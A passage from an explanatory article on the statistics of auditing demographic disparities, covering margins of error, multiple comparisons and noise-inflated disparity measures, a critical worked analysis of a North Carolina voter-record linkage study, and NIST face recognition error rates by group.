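For more than two groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 sets out two of these measures: the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022), a set of slides about a draft of the standard, listed the treatment of zero rates as an open question and described combined scores as deprecated. The published edition covers combined scores only in an informative annex. It requires a test plan, written before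 testing begins, that names the groups, the measures and the size of gap of interest. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide what gap is acceptable. ISO/IEC list the edition as due for revision, and *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of that work to January 2025.

### The margin of error on a difference

A measured rate would vary somewhat if the auditor tested a different sample of people. For a difference between two groups of *n* and *m* independent true matches, the approximate 95% margin of error is

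margin = 1.96 × √[*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n* + *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *m*]

Suppose the system misses 6% of 200 true matches in a small group and 4% of 10,000 in the reference group. The observed gap is 2 points with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1.3 to +5.3 points. A large reference group helps statistically because it reduces this margin, which would be 4.3 points if the reference group also had only 200 true matches.

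Enlarging the reference group soon stops reducing the margin by much, however. Even a reference group of unlimited size would leave a margin of 3.3 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people in the small group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, the auditor would need about 1,200 true matches in the small group. With 200, the true gap would have to be roughly 5 points for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

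Like the test at Texas Health, the formula wrongly gives no uncertainty for a group with no errors. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for each group's rate, which remain sensible even when a group has no errors. Group D's Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, so the data are compatible with its missed match rate being either the lowest in the audit or by far the highest.

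### Comparisons that share a reference group

If the reference group's measured rate happens to be 1 point too low, every other group looks 1 point worse than it should. The errors in the gaps are therefore correlated. For two groups with the same sample size and error rate, the correlation is

correlation = variance of the reference rate ÷ variance of one gap

where the variance is the square of the standard error. With two small groups like the one above and a reference group of 200, the correlation is about 0.40. With a reference group of 10,000, it is about 0.01. So when an audit with a small reference group finds that several groups do worse, those findings are partly one piece of evidence counted several times.

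The margins of error on each group's gap from white people can't be used to tell whether a gap between groups B and C might be due to chance. Both margins include uncertainty about the white rate, which doesn't affect the gap between B and C. To calculate the margin for that gap, a reader needs each group's count of errors and true matches.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a system treats eight groups identically and the auditor tests the other seven against white people, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 30%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This replaces 1.96 in the margin formula with 2.69 for seven comparisons, or 3.12 for all 28 pairs of groups. In the example of 200 and 10,000 true matches, the margin would grow from 3.3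 points to 4.5 with seven comparisons, or 5.3 with 28.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each group with everyone outside it and applies this correction. When tests share a reference group, the correction is stricter than necessary because the tests are correlated and tend to give false alarms together. Dunnett's test, a standard method for comparing several groups with one control group, accounts for the correlation and gives somewhat narrower margins.

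### How noise becomes disparity

Sampling noise can exaggerate the gaps even if an auditor reports a summary measure instead of using tests. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures from research papers, fairness software and general statistics, including the highest rate minus the lowest and the highest divided by the lowest. On average, all six overstated the true differences between groups.

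The lowest of several measured rates tends to be too low by chance and the highest too high, so the range between them tends to be too wide. Suppose a system misses 5% of true matches in the long run in each of five groups, and the audit includes 200 true matches per group. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 1.54 percentage points. The expected range across the five groups is 2.326 standard errors, or about 3.6 points, although the true range is zero.

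The multiplier grows with the number of groups. The values below come from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage.

| Groups of 200, all with a true rate of 5% | Multiplier | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 1.693 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 2.326 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 3.078 | 4.7 points |

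Morla and colleagues discovered the effect through their own mistake. In an early draft, they compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs of a model. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity, although the expected ratio with no disparity is 2.25.

Naming a reference group helps because the auditor can choose which two groups to compare before seeing the results. The measured difference between them is then as likely to be too high as too low, so it averages zero when the true rates are equal. The estimate is biased upward if the auditor instead picks the largest gap after seeing the results or removes the signs before averaging.

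Lum and colleagues offer a correction for one measure, the variance of the group rates. On average:

variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

The auditor can estimate each group's sampling variance as *e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n* and subtract the average from the variance of the measured rates. Suppose five groups have measured rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. Their variance is 2.5 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With 200 true matches per group, the average sampling variance is 2.4, so the corrected variance is only about 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.4 points. Nearly all the measured spread could be noise. With 2,000 true matches per group, the same rates would give a corrected standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

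Many analysts put an interval around the result using the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw new samples from their data, with replacement, and recalculate the measure. But this resampling adds more noise to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the usual sampling variance from each bootstrap result, and call this the double-corrected estimate. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups and 5,000 people. The table shows the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance.

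| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups had the same true performance, the usual bootstrap intervals never included the true value. In a real example, Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, and measured the share of high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals excluded equal performance across groups, but the double-corrected ones did not.

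This doesn't mean that the model treated the groups equally, only that the data couldn't settle the question.

### Tests for face recognition

In face recognition tests, one person often contributes several comparisons, and these are not independent. Someone whose photographs fail to match once is more likely to fail again. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, account for this with the formula

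variance of a missed match rate = *e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ (*nk*)

for *n* people with *k* comparisons each, where ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's comparisons. With 200 people, 6 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.25, the term in square brackets is 2.25. The 1,200 comparisons are therefore only as informative as 533 independent ones, and an auditor who ignored the correlation would report a margin a third too small. The same applies to record linkage when one patient has many records.

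Schuckers and colleagues propose a test of whether all the groups have the same missed match rate, and a simpler method for readers without statistical training. The simpler method puts a single margin around the overall rate and flags any group outside it. To find the margin, the auditor draws new samples of people within each group, keeping all of each person's comparisons together, and records the largest departure by any group from what would be expected if all the rates were equal. The auditor repeats this several hundred times and uses a high percentile of the recorded departures as the margin. This margin allows for multiple comparisons, because having more groups makes a large departure more likely and so widens the margin.

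A follow-up by Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates across Multiple Demographic Groups*, covers people who belong to several kinds of group at once, such as a race and an age group. It also tries a margin that multiplies and divides instead of adding and subtracting, but this margin is fragile. In simulations with 400 people, 10 comparisons each and a missed match rate of 2.5%, the average 95% margin was 1.8 points or a factor of 2.7 with three groups, and 3.0 points or a factor of 290 with six. The factor gets so large because some simulated groups have almost no errors.

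The researchers applied their method to police photographs of 13,160 people, using an openly available face recognition model. The overall missed match rate was 2.96%, with a margin of 0.94 percentage points, giving a range of 2.02% to 3.90%. The rate for white people (5.30%) was above this range, and the rate for Black people (2.41%) was within it. The match threshold was very loose, with a false match rate of 10%, so these rates are weak evidence about systems in use.

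They do illustrate the effect of the reference point. Black people accounted for 81% of the comparisons, so the overall rate was close to their own and white people were the exception. With white people as the reference group, the same data would show a gap of −2.9 points for Black people, and the problem with the white rate would be hidden because that rate would be the baseline.

### Groups too small to test

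Researchers have tried to determine how large a group must be for an audit of it to be useful. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare the share of favourable decisions in each group with the share among everyone outside it. They use a conventional test when the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. For a system that misses 4% of true matches, the equivalent requirement would be about 750 true matches in the group, which would produce about 30 misses.

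For smaller groups, they use a Bayesian method. It first treats all possible rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the data and gives the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. For group D's missed match rate, that range is 0.1% to 16%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be before any result could count as evidence. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group whose decisions are all unfavourable needs at least 35 members before a test can show that it is at a disadvantage. The same reasoning applies to rare errors. If a system misses 4% of true matches overall, a group with no missed matches needs about 91 true matches before the auditor can conclude that the system serves it better than average. Group D has only 20, so no result could support that conclusion. A test could show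 that Group D is at a disadvantage, but only if the system missed at least 4 of the 20, a rate five times the average.

A group whose gap is not statistically significant may therefore still have a serious problem that the audit was too small to detect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such groups as unresolved instead of fair, and publishing their raw gaps, confidence intervals and sizes, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups, although pooling may hide the difference being investigated. The paper also recommends using evidence about how the system works. In a linkage audit, for example, an auditor could check whether the blocking rules separate a person's records when a clerk swaps the first name and surname. If they do, a community that often uses the two interchangeably has a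 problem, even if only 20 of its members are in the test data.

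## A worked audit: linking voter records in North Carolina

North Carolina's public voter register is unusually well suited to an audit. Each voter keeps the same number from year to year, so auditors can tell which records truly match, and voters report their own race and ethnicity. Lam and colleagues took 848,566 records from the October 2022 register, altered some of the names, and tested how well different ways of comparing names linked the altered records to the originals.

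The audit sorts each record into one of three classes: correctly matched, falsely matched (joined to another voter's record) or missed. Both error rates below are therefore shares of records.

### Altering the names

To make the alterations realistic, Lam and colleagues first studied how names in the register change. Over about a decade of records, they compared each voter's record with the same voter's record a year later and found 124,009 differences in forenames (0.17% of comparisons) and 485,807 in surnames (0.67%). An earlier abstract, *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results* (Lam, Ziyad and colleagues, 2024), reports the same counts and covers files of 6.2 to 7.9 million voters.

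Among Black voters, 43% of the forename differences took only one or two single-letter edits, compared with 15% among white voters. Surname changes were larger, and in every group more than half took at least seven edits, as happens when someone replaces a surname altogether.

The researchers then made five altered copies of the 2022 records in each of three settings.

| Setting | Who has altered names | Kind of alteration |
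|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of forenames and 10% of surnames, at the same rate for everyone | One mix for all groups |
| 2 | The same rate in every group | Each group's own mix |
| 3 | 10% overall, but far more in some groups than in others | Each group's own mix |

Comparing Settings 1 and 2 shows the effect of the kind of error, and comparing Settings 2 and 3 shows the effect of exposure to it. Earlier studies often confused the two effects. The distinction matters because better data entry can reduce exposure, while unfamiliar kinds of error need different software.

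An alteration rate of 10% is much higher than the real yearly rates, but it is less extreme for files many years apart. If every change over ten years affected a different voter, about 7% of surnames would change, but fewer than 2% of forenames.

Setting 3 has a more serious problem. Lam and colleagues gave Black, Hispanic and "Other" voters a weight of 0.2, Asian voters 0.15, and every other group 0.1, including white voters and Indigenous or Pacific Islander voters ("Indigenous" from here on). They describe 0.1 as a baseline rate and explain that they knew too little to give Indigenous voters a higher one. But the simulation used the weights as shares of a fixed number of alterations. With equal weights, a group of 500,000 people and a group of 10,000 might each receive 8,000 alterations, which is a rate of 1.6% in the first and 80% in the second.

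White voters received 8.7% of the simulated alterations, which affected about 1% of their names. Indigenous voters received 7.4%, which affected over a third of their forenames and over two-thirds of their surnames. So Indigenous voters had the highest error rate in the simulation, although they were supposed to have the same rate as white voters.

Lam and colleagues call the weights illustrative and the setting a stress test. A stress test is reasonable, but its results for small groups reflect the group's size as much as its names. The researchers could also have taken real rates from the register, since they had already sorted the actual name changes by group.

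### Three ways to compare names

All the methods ran in Splink, an open-source package for record linkage, and used the same blocking rules. The software compared two records only if they had the same birth year, gender and first three letters of the forename. A second rule also required the same surname, but it added no pairs, because any pair that satisfied it also satisfied the first rule. As a result, no method could score a true match if the first three letters of the forename had been altered.

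Lam and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates missed matches for the methods that compare spelling, and they infer that their new method's advantage is, if anything, larger than it looks. That could be right for a system with looser blocking, though they also expect more false matches there.

The plain method measures how similar two spellings are. Its usual form, Jaro–Winkler similarity, starts from the number of letters the names have in common at nearby positions (*c*) and the number of transpositions among them (*t*):

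Jaro similarity = ⅓ × [*c* ÷ length of first name + *c* ÷ length of second name + (*c* − *t*) ÷ *c*]

"Richard" and "Richar" share six letters in the same order, so their similarity is ⅓ × (6/7 + 6/6 + 6/6) = 0.95. Winkler added a bonus for agreement at the start of the name because, as documentation from the Australian National University explains, typing errors are more common towards the end of a word. The bonus raises this pair to 0.97. In examples from Splink's *Choosing String Comparators*, "Richard" scores 0.81 against "Rick" but only 0.60 against "Dick", lower than its 0.74 against "Rachael".

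A single wrong letter lowers the similarity score more for short names than for long ones. "Johnson" and "Johnsen" score 0.94, while "Kim" and "Kin" score 0.82. Splink then sorts the scores into a few levels, such as exact agreement, at least 0.9 and at least 0.8, and gives every pair on a level the same weight. With those cut-offs, one typing error would reduce the weight more for a Kim than for a Johnson.

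Term-frequency adjustment, the second method, gives agreement on a rare name more weight than agreement on a common one. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* presents it as a correction to the Fellegi–Sunter framework, in which agreement on a field otherwise has the same weight whatever the name is. In the earlier example, agreement on a surname earned log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.01) = 6.6 points. The adjustment replaces the 0.01, an average over all names, with the frequency of the name in question. With the same figures for forenames, if 10% of people are called John and 0.1% are called Robin, the adjusted weights are:

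John: log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.1) = 3.2

Robin: log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.001) = 9.9

When the spellings differ slightly, Splink uses the frequency of the more common one, so "Jhon" and "John" get John's adjustment. In Splink's *[FEAT] Exact match level required for TF adjustment*, a discussion on the project's website, a developer concedes this "isn't very sound" except for small typing errors. "Bryan" and "Ryan", for instance, are different names rather than misspellings of the same one.

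The frequencies come from the whole file, so a name that is common in a small group can look rare. If a group makes up 2% of the file, 5% of its members have a certain name and nobody else does, the name's frequency is 0.1%. Two records from the group that agree on the name get 9.9 points for it, when they should get only 4.2. The extra points make true matches in the group easier to find, but they also make false matches more likely.

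The third method, which is new, calculates 13 features of each forename, including its length, its ratio of vowels to consonants, whether it ends in a vowel, whether it has a hyphen and how rare it is. Principal components analysis, a standard technique for condensing data, reduces these to eight scores. The first mostly reflects length, and the second mostly reflects vowels and rarity. The software measures the distance between two forenames on each score and compares it with the distances between different versions of one person's name. It still compares surnames with the term-frequency method. Lam and colleagues call the third method cluster-based, although it doesn't sort names into clusters, and "clusters" below refers to this method.

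This comparison can recognise a forename whose spelling has changed but whose general shape has not. But different forenames can also have the same shape. "Marcus" and "Martin" both have six letters, two vowels, a final consonant and the same first three letters. Unless one name is much rarer than the other, the comparison will treat them as similar, although their Jaro–Winkler similarity is only 0.67. It could easily link the records of a Marcus and a Martin with the same surname and birth year as one voter.

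### Missed matches when errors are unequal

These are the missed match rates in Setting 3, where exposure to errors was unequal.

| | Plain | Adjusted | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.62% | 15.25% | 18.12% |
| Black | 15.76% | 23.88% | 18.72% |
| Hispanic | 63.05% | 51.52% | 28.28% |
| Asian | 55.98% | 46.06% | 21.92% |
| Indigenous | 77.84% | 75.25% | 34.43% |

The gap in miss rates between Black and white voters falls from 13.1 points with the plain method to 8.6 with the adjustment and 0.6 with clusters. Yet the adjustment and clusters both miss more Black voters than the plain method does. From the plain method to clusters, the miss rate rises by 3.0 points for Black voters and 15.5 for white voters, so the gap closes only because results worsen more for white voters. An audit that reported only gaps relative to white voters would make this look like steady progress for Black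 voters.

Clusters improve on the plain method for the other three groups, at least on this measure. They miss fewer than half as many Hispanic, Asian and Indigenous voters.

The adjusted method raised the share of white voters missed to 15%, although the simulation had altered only about 1% of white voters' names. Most of the white voters it missed must therefore have had two identical records.

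The threshold probably explains this. Lam and colleagues set each method's threshold to bring the overall missed match rate as close to 20% as possible. They describe this as a practical choice that prioritizes finding true matches, but a system that misses a fifth of them hardly does that. To miss so many, the adjusted method had to reject some pairs of identical records, and it would have rejected those with common names first. When the surnames are equally common, two records for a John score over 6 points less than two records for a Robin. Because the register is mostly white, common names belong largely to white voters.

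The plain method gives identical records the same score, so its threshold either accepts all of them or rejects all of them. This is probably why it never came close to the target in Setting 3, where its overall missed match rate was 10.84%.

Two other results fit this explanation. In Setting 1, the chance that a record has at least one altered name is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and the plain method missed 19.13% of records. Lam and colleagues also ran the plain method with Levenshtein distance, which counts single-letter edits, in place of Jaro–Winkler. In Setting 3, each group's gap was the same in both versions to a tenth of a point, so both apparently accepted little besides exact agreement.

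The table compares a method that missed 11% of voters with two that missed 19% to 20%. Some of the increase for Black and white voters comes from the stricter thresholds rather than from how the methods compare names. The plain method's results also mostly reflect whose names the simulation altered.

### The same rates under different measures

The table below applies several measures of disparity to the five groups above.

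| Measure | Plain | Adjusted | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate − lowest rate | 75.2 points | 60.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 29.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Highest rate ÷ arithmetic mean | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.42 |
| Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Black rate ÷ white rate, missed matches | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Black rate ÷ white rate, successful matches | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

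The methods rank in the same order on every measure, but the apparent benefit of the term-frequency adjustment depends heavily on the measure. The adjustment cuts the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest by 83%, but it cuts the ratio of the highest rate to the arithmetic mean by only 2%.

The arithmetic mean better reflects what happened to Indigenous voters, who have the highest rate under both methods. Their rate fell only from 77.84% to 75.25%, and the mean of the five rates barely changed. The ratio to the lowest rate fell because the white rate, which was the lowest, rose almost sixfold. If the white rate had stayed at 2.62%, the ratio would have fallen only from 29.7 to 28.7.

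In the last two rows, the plain method's ratio of 0.87 for successful matches would satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though the method misses matches for Black voters six times as often as for white voters.

### When every group has the same number of errors

Settings 1 and 2 allow a fairer comparison of the methods. In Setting 1 the plain method missed 19.1% of voters overall, the adjusted method 20.0% and clusters 18.1%. The next table shows each group's missed match rate minus the white rate, in percentage points.

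| Method and setting | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Setting 1 | +0.1 | +11.9 | +4.4 | +13.6 |
| Plain, Setting 2 | −1.4 | +10.2 | +3.3 | +11.0 |
| Plain, Setting 3 | +13.1 | +60.4 | +53.4 | +75.2 |
| Adjusted, Setting 1 | +0.1 | +5.2 | −1.3 | +11.8 |
| Adjusted, Setting 2 | −1.1 | +4.8 | −2.5 | +11.3 |
| Adjusted, Setting 3 | +8.6 | +36.3 | +30.8 | +60.0 |
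| Clusters, Setting 1 | −2.9 | −3.6 | −10.4 | +5.5 |
| Clusters, Setting 2 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −9.2 | +3.9 |
| Clusters, Setting 3 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +3.8 | +16.3 |

Giving each group its own kinds of error changes none of these gaps by more than 2.6 points, while making exposure unequal changes some of them by more than 50. Lam and colleagues conclude that unequal exposure causes much larger disparities than differences in the kind of error do.

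Differences in exposure probably matter more than differences in kind, but the study can't establish by how much. The differences in kind came from real name changes. The researchers invented the differences in exposure, and the way they distributed the alterations made those differences far larger than the weights suggest. If the inequality in exposure had been mild enough, its effect would have been small too.

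In Setting 1, Hispanic and white voters had the same rate and mix of alterations, yet the plain method missed Hispanic voters 11.9 points more often, so the gap must come from something else about their names or records. Term-frequency adjustment cut the gap to 5.2 points. It also reduced the overall false match rate from 1.87% to 0.98%, with almost the same missed match rate. These results are stronger evidence for the adjustment than anything in Setting 3. Black voters had essentially no gap before the adjustment and a gap of 0.1 points after it.

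The measure of spelling similarity can also matter. With the adjustment in Setting 3, the Hispanic gap was 36.3 points using Jaro–Winkler and 42.7 using Levenshtein distance. Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) report in *The influence of ethnic name characteristics on string similarities* that different measures can give very different similarities for the same pair of names, so an auditor should record which measure the system uses.

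### Asian voters as the reference group

In Setting 3, white voters have the lowest missed match rate of any group with every method. An auditor would therefore get the same gaps by choosing the largest group, a socially advantaged group or the group with the lowest rate as the reference group. In Setting 1 with clusters, the choice makes a large difference, as this table of gaps in percentage points shows.

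| Group | White reference | Asian reference |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +10.4 |
| Black | −2.9 | +7.5 |
| Hispanic | −3.6 | +6.8 |
| Asian | −10.4 | 0 |
| Indigenous | +5.5 | +15.9 |
| Mixed | +0.3 | +10.7 |
| Other | −9.4 | +1.0 |
| Unknown | −3.5 | +6.9 |

With white voters as the reference group, only Indigenous voters are clearly worse off, by 5.5 points. The 0.3-point gap for mixed-race voters is within the margin of error. With Asian voters as the reference group, all seven other groups are worse off, and the gap for Indigenous voters nearly triples to 15.9 points.

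White voters also had a higher false match rate than Asian voters, by 3.1 points, so the gap between the two groups doesn't come from a trade-off between the two kinds of error. A likely reason for the gap is that Asian voters' names are easier to tell apart from the rest of the register. On average, about 25,000 other names start with the same three letters as an Asian voter's forename, compared with 58,000 for a white voter. Under the blocking rules, the software compares the average Asian voter with fewer other people.

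### Missed matches that became false matches

The new method's improvements came with a higher overall false match rate. In Setting 3, the rate was 1.80% with the plain method, 0.55% with the adjustment and 4.28% with clusters. In Setting 1, it reached 7.64% with clusters, or about one record in 13.

False matches were also unevenly distributed across groups. The table shows how far each group's error rates in Setting 3 differed from those of white voters, in percentage points. The "Either" columns give the sum of the two gaps, which is the gap in the share of voters whose records the method failed to match correctly.

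| | Adjusted: missed | Adjusted: false | Adjusted: either | Clusters: missed | Clusters: false | Clusters: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +8.6 | +0.2 | +8.8 | +0.6 | +4.4 | +5.0 |
| Hispanic | +36.3 | +0.2 | +36.5 | +10.2 | +14.7 | +24.9 |
| Asian | +30.8 | −0.2 | +30.6 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Indigenous | +60.0 | +1.9 | +61.9 | +16.3 | +35.2 | +51.5 |

For Indigenous voters, clusters reduced the gap in missed matches from 60.0 points to 16.3 but increased the gap in false matches from 1.9 to 35.2. The combined gap fell by only about 10 points. For Asian voters, the combined gap fell to about a third of its earlier size.

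The sums are possible because Lam and colleagues describe the three outcomes as separate classes. They count a record joined to the wrong voter only as a false match, even though the method also missed the record's true match. But in the linkage of mothers and babies, the missed match rate included babies linked to the wrong mother. By that definition, the clusters method's missed match rate for Indigenous voters would be about 70% to 74%, rather than 34%.

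That range follows from the published figures. Every other group had a higher false match rate than white voters, so the white rate can't exceed the overall rate of 4.28%. The Indigenous rate is 35.2 percentage points higher than the white rate, which puts it between 35.2% and 39.5%. Another 34.4% of Indigenous voters were missed, leaving 26% to 30% correctly matched. With the adjusted method, 22% to 23% were correctly matched. The adjusted method therefore linked most of the Indigenous voters it no longer missed to somebody else's record.

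For Black voters, it isn't even clear that the new method helped. By the same reasoning, the adjusted method matched between 75% and 76% of them correctly, and clusters matched between 73% and 77%.

The false matches may occur because the new method counts a shared forename eight times. Identical forenames agree on all eight scores, and the software may add a separate weight for each. A shared forename could then outweigh a completely different surname. This would help to find a woman who had changed her surname, but would also link her to a stranger with the same forename and birth year.

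Lam and colleagues recommend using more identifiers, such as full dates of birth and addresses, or allowing each record only one match. Either could help considerably. With one match per record, the software would often be unable to choose a stranger's record because it had already matched that record to its own original. They did not test either remedy, so it is unknown how much of the narrower gap in missed matches would remain.

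The abstract misreports the Hispanic and Black gaps with the adjusted method, 36.3 and 8.6 points, as differences in false match rates. The paper's tables show that these are gaps in missed matches, and that both false match gaps were 0.2 points. A reader who relied on the abstract would think the problem was confusing Hispanic voters with other people, when it was failing to find them.

### A later abstract and two other audits

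The January 2026 preprint still appears to be the only full account of the study. *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, a conference abstract by Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), followed in July. It describes the same three settings but reports 8.7 million records, about ten times as many as the preprint. If the team repeated the analysis on a larger file, the results may have changed.

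Some of the abstract's conclusions are hard to reconcile with the preprint. According to the abstract, white voters "consistently have the lowest false negative rates" with the baseline methods, but in the preprint's Setting 2, the plain method missed Black voters 1.4 points less often than white voters. The abstract also describes the new method's increase in false matches as modest, but in the preprint's Setting 3, its false match rate was more than twice the plain method's and almost eight times the adjusted method's.

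The preprint's confidence intervals are little help in judging whether the results would hold elsewhere. The interval for the 8.6-point gap between Black and white voters runs from 8.6 to 8.7, which is narrow because it reflects only the differences among five altered copies of the same register. A different set of weights for Setting 3 could move the gap by many times the interval's width.

A smaller audit, reported in the Greek master's thesis *Μελέτη της μεροληψίας σε αλγόριθμους αντιστοίχισης οντοτήτων* (Αβρονιδάκη, 2026), also used Splink on altered North Carolina voter records, with 10,000 records from each of two files. The system missed 21% of true matches for white voters, 38% for Black voters, 44% for Hispanic voters and 60% for Asian voters. White voters again had the lowest miss rate, but the rate was higher for Asian voters than for Hispanic voters, the opposite of the order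 in Setting 3. The evidence is weak, because software predicted the voters' race from their names and the linkage then used those predictions as a matching field. The sample was also small, with only 134 true matches for Hispanic voters.

Testing on real records avoids the problem of deciding whose names to alter. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Fellegi–Sunter algorithm on Indiana health records, with manual review of 62,000 pairs as the ground truth. According to the results section, the algorithm missed between 1% and 42% of true matches across racial groups in two data sets, although the abstract implies a maximum of 15%. Even 42% is well below the 75% to 78% that the plain and adjusted methods missed for Indigenous voters in North Carolina. But the Indiana figures may be too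 low, because the researchers counted a pair towards a racial group only if both records gave the same race.

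## Auditing face recognition

The large gaps in face recognition are usually in false matches, whereas most of those in the North Carolina audit were in missed matches. The main evidence comes from NIST's 2019 study, in which Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police records, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

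Much of the earlier debate about biased face recognition cited research on software that classifies a person's sex from a single photograph. In one such study, two programs misclassified almost 35% of Black women. Grother and colleagues point out that face recognition is a different task, and that even middling face recognition algorithms had error rates about a tenth as high.

### Which group has the lowest error rate

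Most algorithms had their lowest false match rates for people from Eastern Europe and their highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Some algorithms from China were exceptions. The table compares an algorithm from Imperial College London with one from the Shanghai company Yitu. It gives false matches per million comparisons between different men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

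| Country of birth | Imperial College | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 34 | 32 |
| China | 1,000 | 30 |
| Vietnam | 1,500 | 110 |
| India | 260 | 45 |
| Ghana | 620 | 190 |
| Kenya | 400 | 140 |
| Somalia | 6,800 | 2,500 |

With Polish men as the reference group, Chinese men had about 30 times the false match rate under Imperial's algorithm, but a slightly lower rate under Yitu's. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, which may explain the lower rate. But Yitu's algorithm also had much lower rates than Imperial's for men from Ghana and Kenya, and several other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, had the usual high rates for East Asian faces. An auditor therefore can't tell from where a developer is based which groups will have high false match rates.

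Almost every algorithm did worst with Somali faces. Grother and colleagues rejected mislabelled photographs and small samples as explanations, but could not identify the cause.

The groups ranked differently again on missed matches. In US police photographs, Black people had the lowest missed match rate, and Asian people and American Indians had higher rates than white people. This may have nothing to do with race, because faces change with age and the time between two photographs may have differed between groups. When the algorithms compared immigration portraits with border-crossing photographs, the rates were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Bright backgrounds at the border often left dark-skinned faces underexposed, whereas police photographers follow standards designed for both dark and light skin.

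The group with the lowest error rate depends on the algorithm, the kind of error and the photographs. An auditor who wants to use that group as the reference has to identify it in the system under audit, and may need a different reference group for each kind of error.

### A threshold set on white men

For their charts of US police photographs, Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that the false match rate among white men was 0.0001. With Imperial's algorithm, the rate was 68 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, and 47 times as high for American Indian men.

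As noted earlier, a threshold set this way fixes the reference group's rate at the target, but it also makes it harder to compare how algorithms perform on other groups. Suppose that, at a threshold of 80, an algorithm makes 1 false match per 10,000 pairs of white men and 10 per 10,000 pairs in group B. The developer then improves it for white men only, to 0.1 per 10,000. To bring white men back to 1 per 10,000, the tester has to lower the threshold to 70, where group B's rate is 100 per 10,000. The chart now shows a rate for group B that is ten times higher, although the algorithm gives pairs in group B the same scores as before.

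The charts of immigration photographs mentioned earlier, with a target of 0.00003, also used a threshold set on white men. This is easy to miss because it appears in the captions, while the main text mentions only police photographs.

Using white men rather than all white people as the reference group also matters, because most algorithms make more false matches among women. In one of these charts, a cluster of algorithms had false match rates of about 0.003 for West African women and 0.00012 for Eastern European women. The West African women's rate is 100 times the target for white men but only 25 times the rate for Eastern European women, because the first comparison includes the difference between the sexes as well as the difference between regions.

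### NIST's current table

NIST now publishes a running table of false match rates, last updated in March 2025. It avoids this problem by setting one threshold per algorithm on the overall rate. The table divides people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and each comparison pairs two people from the same group.

The three columns described earlier, which use Eastern Europe as the reference, take the geometric mean over age groups and sexes within each region. Two more columns compare women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35. In all five, the algorithm whose ratio is closest to 1 ranks first. The remaining measures, such as the highest rate divided by the lowest, use no reference group. NIST's separate table of missed matches has only measures without a reference group.

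An algorithm can rank well in one set of columns and badly in the other. In this invented example, both algorithms average 30 false matches per million comparisons.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 20 |
| East Africa | 36 | 76 |
| East Asia | 48 | 4 |
| South Asia | 30 | 20 |
| East Africa ÷ Eastern Europe | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| East Asia ÷ Eastern Europe | 8.0 | 0.2 |
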